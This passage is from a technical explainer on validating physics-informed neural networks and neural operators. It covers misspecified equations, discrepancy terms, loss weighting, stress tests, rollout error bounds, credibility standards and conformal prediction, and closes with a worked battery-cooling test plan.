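If the rod's initial profile is $\sin n\pi x$, the predicted decay rate is too high by $(n^2-1)k$, so the error grows for finer patterns. On a rod twice as long, the predicted decay rate for a single hump is too low, at 0.50 instead of 1.25.

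### Why an equation cannot test itself

The residual check passes for a general reason:

1. A residual test measures how closely the output satisfies the encoded equation.
2. A well-trained network satisfies that equation closely whether or not it describes the real system.
3. A small residual is therefore no more likely if the equation is right than if it is wrong, so it is not evidence that the equation is right.

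Any other check that reuses the equation would miss the mistake too. The heat balance in the table uses flows computed from $D'$. A certified error bound would only limit how far the network's solution is from the exact solution of the wrong equation, and a conventional solver run with $D'$ would agree with the network. To find the mistake, the engineer needs evidence from outside the loss, such as a directly measured heat flow, a diffusion constant from a handbook or an experiment with a different starting temperature.

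The second premise fails when no function satisfies both the wrong equation and the data. Training then leaves a visible residual or a poor fit. *Euler operators for mis-specified physics-informed neural networks* calls a problem mis-specified when the given equations have no solution that agrees with the real-world data. By that definition, the leaky rod experiment is not mis-specified, because the heat equation with $D'=0.201$ fits every measurement.

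The held-out measurements are evidence from outside the loss, and they justify using the network to predict more of the same experiment. However, held-out data support an equation only to the extent that the equation could have failed to fit them. These measurements contain only one piece of information about the equation, the decay rate, and $D'$ can be adjusted to match any decay rate. A rod with no diffusion and a leak of $k'=1.987$ would fit equally well, as would any combination with $D'\pi^2+k'=1.987$.

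A starting temperature that mixes $\sin\pi x$ and $\sin2\pi x$ can show that the heat equation is wrong. The second shape decays 2.5 times as fast as the first, but the heat equation requires a factor of 4 for any $D'$. Late, noisy measurements could still fit the heat equation, because the second shape shrinks by about 95% relative to the first in each unit of time.

### Networks trained on the wrong physics

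Zou, Meng and Karniadakis, in *Correcting model misspecification in physics-informed neural networks* (2024), add a correction $s$, represented by a second network, to the suspect equation. They train both networks together on the measurements and the corrected equation. Zhou, Feng and colleagues, in *Latent representation learning based model correction and uncertainty quantification for PDEs* (2026), tested this method on a fluid that thickens when sheared, in a box with a moving lid. They had 400 measurements of each velocity component and a dense grid of pressures. A model with a fitted constant viscosity had errors of 9.8% and 16.3% in the two velocity components. Adding the correction reduced these to 1.3% and 2.2%. Their own method, in which the solution and correction share an internal representation, had errors of 1.0% and 1.2%.

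They also studied an equation in time only, $u'=f+\lambda u(1-u)$ with $\lambda=1.5$. They replaced the reaction term with $\lambda\cos u$ and fitted $\lambda$ to 80 noise-free measurements of $u$ and $f$. The error was 3.2% in $u$ and 1.1% in $f$, but 42% in the reaction term. The fitted $\lambda$ was $0.237\pm0.002$, and this narrow range did not indicate that the reaction term had the wrong form.

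When Zhou, Feng and colleagues solved the equation again with the learned reaction term, the error in $u$ rose from 3.2% to 10.7%. Solving again is a useful check because a PINN with soft constraints can fit the data more closely by violating its equation slightly, which a conventional solver cannot do. This check would not expose the leak in the rod, because the network there already solves its equation exactly.

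In *Physics-guided correction for operator learning under model misspecification*, Ma, Boullé and colleagues (2026) compared wrong physics with no physics. They trained DeepONets on measurements alone, or on measurements combined with the correct equation, a wrong equation, or the wrong equation with a learned correction. The table gives relative errors for the horizontal velocity in the box and the total displacement of the beam.

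| Problem and mistake | Correct equation | Wrong equation | Data only | Wrong equation with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion–reaction, $k_ru$ replaced by $k_r$ | 0.09% | 161% | 0.36% | 0.19% |
| Burgers, false cubic term added | 0.79% | 14.2% | 2.07% | 0.99% |
| Burgers, advection omitted | 0.79% | 7.98% | 2.07% | 1.01% |
| Burgers, diffusion omitted | 0.79% | 6.64% | 2.07% | 0.95% |
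| Flow in a box, constant viscosity assumed | 0.66% | 22.1% | 1.77% | 0.82% |
| Compressed beam, linear elasticity assumed | 0.05% | 1.15% | 0.42% | 0.21% |

In every row, putting the wrong physics in the loss gave worse results than leaving physics out. The first error is so large partly because $u$ is mostly well below 1 in that problem, so leaving out the factor $u$ makes the reaction term several times too strong. These results depend on the loss weights, since a wrong equation with a weight of zero would have no effect.

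*Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Extensions* (2024) argues that even imperfect physical knowledge helps a network learn from small, noisy datasets. The last column supports this, provided the network can depart from the imperfect equation. In the three Burgers tests, however, the learned correction terms were wrong by 19% to 25%, even though the corrected solutions were within about 1% of the truth.

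### Why a correction can absorb the known physics

Statisticians studied this problem long before PINNs existed. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, set out to correct for the errors that remain even when a model's parameters fit as well as possible. In their approach, a measurement $z$ at setting $x$ is

$$z=\eta(x,\theta)+\delta(x)+\varepsilon .$$

Here $\eta$ is the model's prediction with parameters $\theta$, $\delta$ is the model discrepancy and $\varepsilon$ is measurement noise. The discrepancy $\delta$ is treated as an unknown smooth function and inferred together with $\theta$.

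*UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (O'Hagan, 2016) illustrates what happens without $\delta$, using a machine that turns effort $x$ into work. The machine's true efficiency is 0.65 at low effort, but friction lowers it as effort rises. The model ignores friction and assumes work is $\beta x$. With 11 measurements at efforts between 2 and 6, the estimate of $\beta$ was $0.533\pm0.023$. With 91 measurements it was $0.528\pm0.007$, which is more precise but no closer to 0.65.

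A second example shows how a wrong model can fail outside the data it was fitted to. An object in a hot medium warms up, then cools as the medium cools. O'Hagan fitted a model with the wrong cooling law to 91 measurements from early in the warming. The model predicted that the object's temperature would peak at time 5.0, but the true peak was at 2.2.

Missing physics can also inflate the estimated noise. *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) fitted a simplified blood-flow model to data from a fuller model with an extra resistance. As that extra resistance grew, the estimate of the simplified model's own resistance became more biased, and the measurement noise was overestimated by more. Similarly, the error in $D'$ for the leaky rod is $k/\pi^2$, which grows in proportion to the leak.

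Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014) added a discrepancy term to the machine model. The range of plausible efficiencies became much wider and no longer got worse with more data, but it still missed the true value of 0.65. Predictions were good within the range of the data but remained unreliable outside it. O'Hagan explains that the parameter $\theta$ and the discrepancy $\delta$ are not identifiable, because for every value of $\theta$, some $\delta$ makes the model match reality perfectly.

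The rod shows how this works in a PDE. Add a free correction $s$ to the heat equation. The hump then satisfies the corrected equation for every $D'$, provided that

$$s=-(1.987-\pi^2D')\,u .$$

The temperatures are identical for all three values of $D'$, but the corrections differ. With $D'=0.1$ the correction is $-u$, which is the true leak. With $D'=0$ it is $-1.987u$, which includes all the diffusion as well as the leak. With $D'=0.3$ it is $+0.97u$, a heat source that does not exist.

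A flow example in the work of Zhou, Feng and colleagues has the same ambiguity. They assumed a constant viscosity $\mu_1$ for a fluid in a channel that becomes thinner when sheared, and derived the exact correction. With their other values inserted, it is

$$s(y)=64\,\mu_1|y|^3-1,$$

where $y$ is the distance from the centre line. They fixed $\mu_1$ at 0.1, but any other value has its own correction and gives the same velocity. Their network can learn $s$ accurately without providing any evidence that the viscosity is 0.1.

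More information can resolve the ambiguity. For the machine, Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan required the discrepancy to be zero at zero effort and to become more negative as effort rises, as expected from friction. *A Statistician's Overview of Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Spatio-Temporal Data* (2025) similarly warns that a PINN with a separate correction network needs enough prior information about the spatial scale of the discrepancy.

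For the rod, we can require the correction to have the form $-k'u$ and measure two starting shapes. Their decay rates give

$$\pi^2D'+k'=1.987,\qquad 4\pi^2D'+k'=4.948,$$

and the only solution is the correct one, $D'=0.1$ and $k'=1$.

*Discrepancy Modeling Framework* (2022) recommends learning missing physics as part of the dynamics, rather than correcting the finished output, when the true dynamics are unknown. For the fluid, this could mean learning how viscosity depends on shear. Reyes, Howard and colleagues did this from velocity measurements alone in *Learning Unknown Physics of non-Newtonian Fluids* (2021). The learned law agreed with the true one at high shear rates but not near zero, where the true formula has an unphysical singularity. With this law, their PINN could solve the flow equation from boundary conditions alone. A correction that depends only on position, like $s(y)$,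 would not carry over to a different channel.

To decide whether a correction is needed, *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends checking the errors left after fitting and adding a discrepancy term if they show a smooth or correlated pattern. This advice is sensible, but it would not reveal the leak in the single-hump experiment, where fitting leaves no errors.

### Checking which coefficient a network has learned

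Sometimes the mistake is a wrong number in a configuration file, and there are no measurements to compare with. McShannon and Dietrich (2026), in *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks*, deliberately trained PINNs with wrong coefficients. In one test, the documentation gave a Reynolds number of 400 for flow in a box, but the networks were trained at 600. After 25,000 training steps, their average loss was 0.0063, lower than the 0.0075 of networks trained at 400. The networks trained at 400 had the lower loss only after further training with L-BFGS.

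A higher Reynolds number means a smaller viscosity, which shrinks one term of the residual, so the loss can fall even if the solution is no better. The smaller term cannot directly explain the whole difference in loss, because the boundary terms made up more than 80% of the loss and were also lower. McShannon and Dietrich also tried six checks based on the loss, including ensembles of networks trained with other coefficients, and each was unreliable in at least one setting.

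Their alternative is to calculate the coefficient from the trained network. Write the residual as $A-\nu B$, where $B$ is the part that the coefficient $\nu$ multiplies. For the rod, $A=\partial\hat u/\partial t$ and $B=\partial^2\hat u/\partial x^2$. The coefficient that makes the residual smallest over a set of sample points, and the relative size of what remains, are

$$\hat\nu=\frac{A\cdot B}{B\cdot B},\qquad \rho=\frac{\|A-\hat\nu B\|^2}{\|A\|^2}.$$

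To estimate the uncertainty in $\hat\nu$, they divide the domain into 64 tiles and recompute it on random selections of tiles. They flag a network if $\hat\nu$ differs from the documented value by more than 2.576 standard errors.

On Burgers' equation, this test flagged only 3 of 300 correctly trained networks. It flagged every network whose coefficient was wrong by 2% or more, and 9 of 12 with a 1% error. It works less well if the network solves its own equation poorly. For fluid in a box with a moving lid, the velocity jumps at the lid's corners, and no smooth network can represent that jump. The recovered coefficient was off by 11.9% in this case. Smoothing the lid's velocity reduced the error to 0.085%.

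The test can also miss an error when the wrong number is built into the network's architecture. McShannon and Dietrich studied the blow-up of a simplified one-dimensional fluid model, where smooth solutions exist only for isolated values of the blow-up rate. When they used the wrong rate in both the equation and the architecture, neither $\rho$ nor comparing $\hat\nu$ with the rate used in training revealed errors of up to 2%. The residual was as small as for correct networks, so a network can nearly satisfy a wrong equation that probably has no smooth solution.

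For the leaky rod, $\hat\nu$ would be 0.201, the same value as in the engineer's records. The test can show that a network doesn't match its documentation, but not that the documented equation is wrong for the real rod.

### How penalty weights decide which law is broken

Now suppose the engineer fixes the diffusion constant at its true value of 0.1 and still leaves out the leak. The heat equation then requires a decay rate of 0.987, but the measurements require 1.987. As a simplified version of the PINN loss, let the network choose only the decay rate $\lambda$ and minimise

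$$w_r(\lambda-0.987)^2+w_d(\lambda-1.987)^2,$$

where $w_r$ and $w_d$ are the weights of the equation and the data. The minimum is at

$$\lambda=\frac{0.987\,w_r+1.987\,w_d}{w_r+w_d}.$$

Equal weights on the equation and the data give $\lambda = 1.487$, which differs by 0.5 from both the equation's rate and the measured rate. If the equation has nine times the weight of the data, $\lambda$ is 1.087, which differs from the equation's rate by 0.1 and from the measured rate by 0.9. The two differences are inversely proportional to the weights. If the equation included the leak, both loss terms would be smallest at $\lambda = 1.987$, and every choice of weights would give the right answer.

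A wrong equation with a moderate weight can still be useful if the data are noisy. *Effective Dimensionality as an Operator Invariant for Physics-Preserving Constraint Adaptation* (2026) separates the prediction error into variance from measurement noise and bias from wrong physics. The equation can suppress noise but also pulls the solution towards the wrong answer.

The weights on the loss terms matter even if all the laws are correct, because training rarely satisfies every term. In *Dual-Network PINNs for Optimal Control* (2026), the loss for a mass on a spring combined the cost of controlling the mass with a penalty for violating its equation of motion. At first, the network reduced the control cost by obeying the equation only weakly, so its solution was inadmissible. Raising the penalty weight to 1,000 brought the equation's residual below $10^{-7}$, with a control cost close to that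 of classical methods.

Choosing the penalty weight by validation error alone can favour a network that violates the constraints more. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) tested this on a model of a distillation process. A network without any physics had a mean squared validation error of $4.3\times10^{-8}$ and violated the known constraints by 0.239. The PINN with the lowest validation error had a penalty weight of 0.1. Its error was $2.4\times10^{-3}$, more than 50,000 times larger, while its violation was only slightly smaller, at 0.205.

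Validation error may also fail to distinguish the networks. *PL-KKT-hPINN* (2026) compared an unconstrained network, a PINN with penalties and a network with built-in constraints, and found nearly identical prediction errors. The PINN violated the constraints somewhat less than the unconstrained network, but orders of magnitude more than the one with built-in constraints.

A small change in the relative weight of the data and physics losses can abruptly switch which requirement the network violates. *Data vs. Physics* (2021) plotted the two losses against each other for many weights, on diffusion and fluid-flow problems. For some settings, the curve of best achievable pairs was concave. Minimising a weighted sum then favours the two ends of the curve, where one loss is low and the other is high.

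It is therefore worth training with several loss weights and recording each violation separately, in its own physical units. For the rod with $D'$ fixed at 0.1, the error would move between the equation and the data without disappearing, which suggests either a conflict between them or unfinished training. A longer run can help distinguish the two. With $D'$ free to vary, both violations would be zero at every weight, and the engineer would see no sign of the leak.

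## How much testing is enough before a solver is relied on?

Suppose a neural solver passes 300 random test cases like those it was trained on. If its true failure rate on such cases were 1% or more, it would pass all 300 less than 5% of the time, because $0.99^{300}\approx0.049$. So we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of them. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, we would need about 3,000 passes in a row. Neither result bounds the failure rate on other kinds of cases, and most users eventually encounter some of those.

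### Stress tests

Shikhman measured how much accuracy three kinds of neural operator lose on unfamiliar cases. The five equations included two that have not come up yet: the nonlinear Schrödinger equation, which describes certain waves, and the Black–Scholes equation, which gives the price of a financial option. Shikhman trained 50 networks for each combination of architecture and equation, 750 in total, on 128 to 512 examples each. The tests then applied up to five kinds of shift:

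- a parameter outside its training range, such as a lower viscosity
- a new family of boundary conditions, or for Black–Scholes a new kind of payoff (the option's value when it expires)
- a finer or coarser grid
- a longer rollout
- small disturbances added to the input

The degradation factor is the worst error under a shift divided by the same network's error on familiar cases. The table gives averages over the 50 networks.

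| Equation and shift | Fourier neural operator | DeepONet | Convolutional neural operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, coefficient | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Poisson, boundary | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Poisson, grid | 18.4 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Poisson, disturbed input | 11.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Schrödinger, strength of nonlinearity | 3.9 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Schrödinger, grid | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Schrödinger, rollout | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
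| Navier–Stokes, viscosity | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Navier–Stokes, grid | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Navier–Stokes, rollout | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Black–Scholes, volatility | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Black–Scholes, payoff | 6.3 | 2.3 | 12.2 |
| Black–Scholes, grid | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, rollout | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

(Disturbed inputs had little effect on the other four equations, with factors between 0.91 and 1.05.)

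The Fourier neural operator was the most accurate on familiar cases for all five equations, but it was often not the most robust. On Poisson's equation, its error rose 18-fold when the grid changed. The convolutional operator had the largest error on familiar Poisson cases, but that error hardly rose under any shift. It was also the least robust to new payoffs, so a network that is robust on one equation may not be robust on another.

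A user choosing between networks should compare their errors under the shift, not their degradation factors. A network whose error rises from 1% to 18% has a far worse factor than one whose error rises from 30% to 31%, but it is still more accurate. A factor below 1 can also be misleading. The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation is chaotic, so an accurate forecast should get worse with time. If a DeepONet's error falls slightly in a longer rollout, its forecasts were probably poor from the start.

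Individual networks also differed widely from the averages. The Fourier operator on a new grid had a mean of 18.4 and a standard deviation of 5.6, and the convolutional operator with new payoffs had a mean of 12.2 and a standard deviation of 7.8. Anyone who plans to use a particular network therefore has to test that network. The size of the shift matters too. The boundary swap described earlier raised the error on Poisson's equation five- to eightfold, compared with 1.5-fold here.

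### How errors grow in a rollout

Let $\Phi$ be the exact map from one time step to the next and $\hat\Phi$ the network's version. Suppose that a single step from any state on the true path adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$. Suppose also that the network multiplies the distance between two states by at most $L$. If $u_j$ is the true state after $j$ steps, $\hat u_j$ is the predicted one and $e_j=\|\hat u_j-u_j\|$ is the error, then

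$$
\begin{aligned}
e_{j+1} &=\|\hat\Phi(\hat u_j)-\Phi(u_j)\|\\
&\le\|\hat\Phi(\hat u_j)-\hat\Phi(u_j)\|+\|\hat\Phi(u_j)-\Phi(u_j)\|\\
&\le L\,e_j+\varepsilon .
\end{aligned}
$$

The first term is the old error after one more pass through the network, and the second is the new error. Starting from $e_0=0$ and repeating this $m$ times gives the bound that Shikhman proves:

$$e_m\le\varepsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{m-1}).$$

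With a one-step error of 0.001, the bound is:

| Amplification factor $L$ | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.007 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1.1 | 0.016 | 138 |

After ten steps the three bounds are still close together, so a short test can easily miss the difference. With a bound of 138, a small one-step error does not guarantee a small error at step 100, although the actual error may be lower than the bound because errors can cancel.

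The right value of $L$ depends on the equation. For the rod with $D=1$, length 1 and both ends held at zero, any disturbance shrinks to at most about 0.91 of its size in 0.01 units of time, so an accurate network with that time step should also damp errors. A network for a chaotic equation must have $L$ above 1 to reproduce how nearby states move apart.

A tester can estimate $L$ by disturbing a state slightly and measuring how much the disturbance grows in one step. The tested states should include some from late in a rollout, because the bound requires $L$ to hold there too and those states may differ from the training data. The largest growth in a few trials is only a lower limit on $L$, so it is also worth running a rollout at least as long as the intended use.

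### What is the reference solution worth?

Most of these tests treat a conventional solver's output as the truth. In a time step where the exact solution multiplies the hump $\sin\pi x$ on the rod by $e^{-0.1}\approx0.905$, it multiplies the finer shape $\sin n\pi x$ by $e^{-0.1n^2}$. Implicit Euler, a common numerical method, multiplies that finer shape by $1/(1+0.1n^2)$ instead.

A simple model multiplies $\sin n\pi x$ by $1-\theta n^2$. Fitting it to the implicit solver's result for the single hump gives $\theta=0.0909$.

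| Starting shape | Exact factor | Implicit solver | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sin\pi x$ | 0.905 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| $\sin2\pi x$ | 0.670 | 0.714 | 0.636 |
| $\sin3\pi x$ | 0.407 | 0.526 | 0.182 |

On the second shape, the model's error is 0.034 and the implicit solver's is 0.044, so the model is more accurate than its training data. On the third shape, the model's error is almost twice the solver's. A tester who used the solver as the reference on the second shape would measure the model's error as 0.078, more than double the true figure, and would measure an error of 0.044 even for the exact solution.

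Koehler and Thuerey (2025), in *Neural Emulator Superiority*, proved for simple models of advection, diffusion and Poisson's equation that an emulator can become more accurate than the solver that produced its training data. They then observed this in real networks. In rollouts of the advection equation, nearly all the architectures they tried became more accurate than the training solver. For Burgers' equation, they trained a network on the smooth early stage of simulations from a solver that stopped its calculations too soon. For a limited number of steps, the network moved the later shocks more accurately than that solver did.

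This may be compatible with Patel's finding, described earlier, that networks copy their training solver's errors almost perfectly, because Koehler and Thuerey also expect a network to be no better than its solver on the first step from familiar states. The advantage appears later in a rollout or on new kinds of states, and it requires a training solver with sizeable errors. They stress that it also depends on the equation, the solver and the architecture. So a network can't be relied on to correct its training data, but when it disagrees with the reference, it may occasionally be the more accurate of the two.

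Rerunning some cases on a finer grid gives an estimate of the reference's error. If the method is second-order, halving the grid spacing cuts its error to a quarter, so the finer run's remaining error is about a third of the difference between the two runs. This estimate is called Richardson extrapolation. If it puts the reference's error at 1% and the network differs from the reference by 3%, the network's true error is between about 2% and 4%. If the network differs by only 0.5%, the test cannot show whether the network or the reference is closer to the truth.

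### Is the network better than the alternative?

A user who doesn't need high accuracy can also run a conventional solver faster by using a coarser grid. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) checked papers against two rules for a fair comparison. The first was to compare at equal accuracy or equal running time, and the second was to compare with an efficient conventional method. Of the 76 papers they found that claimed to beat a standard method on a fluid-related equation, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule.

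McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger conventional solvers, which outperformed the neural solvers in seven. The Fourier neural operator was still faster, but by 7 times instead of up to 1,000, because a better conventional method reached the same accuracy on a grid of 7 by 7 cells.

The review left out PINNs because standard methods were already known to be faster for problems of this kind. Its search ended in April 2023 and covered only fluid-related equations, so the 79% doesn't cover later work or other fields.

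Since then, some benchmarks have started to match accuracy and count costs. Zhang, Marwah and colleagues (2026), in *Breakeven complexity*, calculate how many problems a network must solve before it pays for itself:

$$N^*=\frac{B}{C_{\text{conv}}-C_{\text{net}}},$$

where $B$ is the cost of generating the training data and training the network. $C_{\text{conv}}$ is the cost of one conventional solution with the network's accuracy, and $C_{\text{net}}$ is the cost of one prediction. If the network costs more per problem than the matched solver, it never pays for itself. On two-dimensional problems with periodic boundaries, some networks needed hundreds of thousands of predictions to break even. The number fell as the problems became harder, for example with more dimensions, longer rollouts or higher Reynolds numbers.

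*Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs* (Huang and Stuart, 2026) compares neural operators with conventional solvers on flow through porous ground, a two-dimensional fluid flow and the air pressure on vehicles. The comparison favours the neural operators because it leaves out the computation needed to train them. In all three problems, neural operators were faster when low or moderate accuracy was enough, and conventional solvers did better when high accuracy was required. More data or a larger network brought diminishing returns.

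A network can also be less accurate than a method that builds in more knowledge of the equation. In *Numerical PDE solvers outperform neural PDE solvers* (2025), a solver with adjustable parameters was about ten times as accurate as a Fourier neural operator. But the form of the equation is built into that solver, so it has to be changed to handle a wider class of equations. The review *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026) likewise finds no single best family of solvers, and recommends choosing by the equation, the geometry, the required reliability and the number of problems to solve.

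### What credibility standards ask for

Engineers and regulators faced the question of how much testing is enough long before neural solvers existed. In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard for assessing computational models of medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built on it in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), and its staff explained the approach in a webinar of the same title (2024). The process has nine steps, in three groups:

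1. State the question about the real world, state what part the model will play in answering it, and assess the risk of relying on the model.
2. Choose the kinds of evidence, set a goal for each, and judge in advance whether meeting those goals would be enough.
3. Carry out the plan, judge whether the results are good enough, and write a report.

For a metal implant, the question might be whether it resists fatigue fracture under the worst expected load. The risk of relying on a model to answer it depends on how much the model influences the decision and how much harm a wrong decision could do. If the manufacturer also tests real implants for fracture, the model has less influence. If the model is the only evidence and a fracture could kill a patient, the risk is high, and the testing of the model should be correspondingly rigorous. A low-risk use might only require comparing the model with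 one test sample, while a high-risk use might need enough samples for a statistical conclusion.

The FDA recommends evidence that the code works, an estimate of its numerical error and a comparison with real data, but it sets no universal pass mark. Brent Craven of the FDA noted that the V&V 40 standard does not turn this evidence into a credibility score, and that the decision often depends on a justification.

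Neural solvers fit awkwardly into this framework because the guidance covers models based on physical principles and excludes purely statistical ones. Most neural operators are machine-learning models trained on the results of a physics-based model, which the FDA's Pras Pathmanathan described as hybrids. He advised assessing the two parts of a hybrid separately as far as possible and consulting the agency early.

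Testing a neural operator could mean validating the simulator first and then checking how well the network reproduces it. The errors can add up, so if the simulator is within 2% of reality and the network is within 3% of the simulator, the network may be wrong by about 5%.

Guidance for machine learning is less developed. The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) applies the same ideas of question, context and risk to AI models that supply evidence about drugs. ASME's *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification (VVUQ)* page lists a machine learning group, VVUQ 70, alongside groups for fluids, nuclear systems and medical devices. Joshua Kaizer of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, who chairs ASME's subcommittee on AI, has proposed a framework in *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine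 Learned Models, Revisited*.

The most specific advice for scientific machine learning comes from Jakeman and colleagues, who make 16 recommendations. They ask developers to describe four sets of conditions, for verification, calibration, validation and actual use. Their example is a model of the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland. Developers could verify it on simple cases, calibrate it with measured surface speeds, and then validate it against the past decade's movement of the line where the ice begins to float. But the model's purpose is to predict the glacier's mass in 2100, which nobody can measure yet.

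Weather forecasters are in a better position, because they can compare every forecast with the weather a few days later. They still need separate evidence for rare events and for other uses of the model, such as studying the limits of predictability.

Jakeman and colleagues also recommend retraining the model with different data samples and random seeds, and comparing it with alternatives. The required accuracy depends on the purpose. They suggest that an error of 1% might be acceptable for a sea-level forecast, while aerospace design may need much greater accuracy.

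### What does a 90% interval cover?

Another of their recommendations is to state the uncertainty of every prediction. A popular way to do this is conformal prediction:

1. Collect solved cases that the network has not trained on, say 99 of them.
2. Calculate the network's error on each and sort the errors by size.
3. For a 90% interval, take the 90th smallest error, $q$, and report each new prediction as accurate to within $\pm q$.

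If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, the interval has at least a 90% probability of containing the reference value. This holds for any network, but an inaccurate one will have wide intervals.

The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets. *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators* (2026) shows that, under weak assumptions, the coverage with any one set follows a Beta distribution. With 99 calibration cases, its standard deviation is 3 percentage points, so coverage of 87% would not be unusual. With 999 cases, the standard deviation is less than 1 point.

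Solved cases take a lot of computation to produce, so *Calibrated Physics-Informed Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) replaces the error in step 2 with the size of the residual, which can be calculated without them. The 90% then applies to the residual instead of the error, so nine in ten new predictions should violate the equation by no more than the stated amount.

A network that always predicts a cold rod has zero residual, so it would get the narrowest possible interval and perfect coverage even though its temperatures were wrong. Turning a limit on the residual into a limit on the error requires a certified bound like those described earlier.

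*Physics-Informed Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses the residual differently. It calibrates on solved cases, so the coverage refers to the solution, and it widens the interval where the residual $R$ is large:

$$\hat u\pm q\,(1+\lambda|R|).$$

With $q=0.02$ and $\lambda=1$, the interval is $\pm0.02$ where the residual is zero and $\pm0.10$ where it is 4. This variation in width is useful if large residuals tend to accompany large errors. Otherwise, the coverage still holds on average, but the widths are misleading.

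The researchers withdrew an earlier version of that paper because it included a false theorem, that coverage would hold across a chain of models as long as each stage produced inputs with the right distribution for the next. In their counterexample, $x$ is drawn uniformly from between 1 and 2 and the correct output is $x$, but the model returns $3-x$. The outputs have exactly the right distribution, yet almost every one is wrong, and the coverage is zero. Similarly, the states in a rollout may look realistic and still be wrong.

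For a single PINN, *A Conformal Prediction Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) calibrates its intervals on known solution values at sample points. The 90% then refers to locations within one problem, so all the misses could lie in a thin layer next to a wall, where an engineer may most need the answer. Millard, Lindemann and Baheri (2025), in *Split Conformal Prediction in the Function Space with Neural Operators*, extend the method to whole solution fields and correct the intervals when the grid changes.

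None of these guarantees holds for every new kind of problem. *Multi-Granularity Conformal Prediction for Reliable Neural-Operator Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (2026) got close to 90% coverage for the drag of cars similar to its calibration examples. The guarantee does not extend to new kinds of shapes, so the paper recommends adding a separate measure of how unfamiliar a shape is.

### A test plan for a battery cooling system

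Suppose a carmaker wants to compare 20,000 layouts of cooling channels for a battery. A neural operator predicts the temperatures during a fast charge in 100 steps of 10 seconds. The engineers will keep the 20 layouts with the lowest predicted temperatures, simulate those with a conventional solver and build a prototype of the best one. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

1. Define the decision. The question is which layouts keep every cell below 45 °C, and the engineers can accept an error of 2 °C in the hottest cell. Writing this down shows which mistakes matter. The later simulations will catch a bad layout that the network accepts, but nobody will notice a good layout that it rejects.

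2. Check the reference. Rerun a few simulations on a grid twice as fine. If the hottest cell goes from 44.0 °C to 44.6 °C and the method is second-order, the original grid was wrong by about 0.8 °C. That would use up much of the 2 °C allowance, so the engineers should use the finer grid for testing.

3. Compare the costs. Suppose the training data take 500 simulations of two hours each and training takes 50 hours. A coarser simulation as accurate as the network takes 10 minutes, and a prediction takes one second. The network breaks even after about 6,300 layouts. Another 300 simulations for testing, which the formula from Zhang and colleagues leaves out, raise this to about 9,900. The network is therefore worth considering for 20,000 layouts but not for 5,000.

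4. Test familiar cases. Simulate 300 random layouts and compare the hottest cell, not just the average temperature. Retrain the network with a few different seeds. This can reveal ordinary inaccuracy, small hot spots that the network smooths away, and results that depend on a lucky seed.

5. Test known physics. If material properties don't vary with temperature, raising the coolant's inlet temperature and all starting temperatures by 10 °C should raise every prediction by 10 °C. Extra heat should never cool a cell. If the battery produces a steady 2 kW and water flows through at 0.1 kg per second, the outlet should settle 4.8 °C above the inlet, provided that no heat escapes elsewhere. These tests need no reference solution and can reveal a wrong response to the inputs or a loss of energy.

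6. Look for the limits. Increase the heat, reduce the flow and try channels with more bends, each time until the error passes 2 °C. Also run the prediction for 200 steps and disturb a few states along the way. This shows where the engineers should stop using the network, and whether errors are already growing quickly by step 100.

7. Add an uncertainty. Use the errors on the 300 test layouts to calculate an interval for the hottest cell. A layout whose interval includes 45 °C needs a simulation before anyone accepts or rejects it. The stated coverage won't apply to the 20 finalists. By choosing the lowest predicted temperatures, the engineers also favour layouts whose temperatures the network underestimates, so they have to simulate every finalist.

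8. Measure the prototype. Keep these measurements separate from any used to adjust the model. They can reveal physics that the simulator leaves out, such as poor thermal contact between the cells and the cooling plate. The network would have learned the same omission, so the earlier comparisons with the simulator could not show it.

9. Keep checking. Flag inputs outside the tested range and repeat the tests after any retraining. ASME's VVUQ 50.1 guide similarly treats verification and validation as part of a model's whole life, from its requirements to its retirement. The engineers should also simulate a random sample of rejected layouts. If 300 of them all deserved rejection, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the rejected layouts were good. With nearly 20,000 rejected, that could still be almost 200 good designs, and the carmaker has to decide whether finding them is worth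 more simulations.
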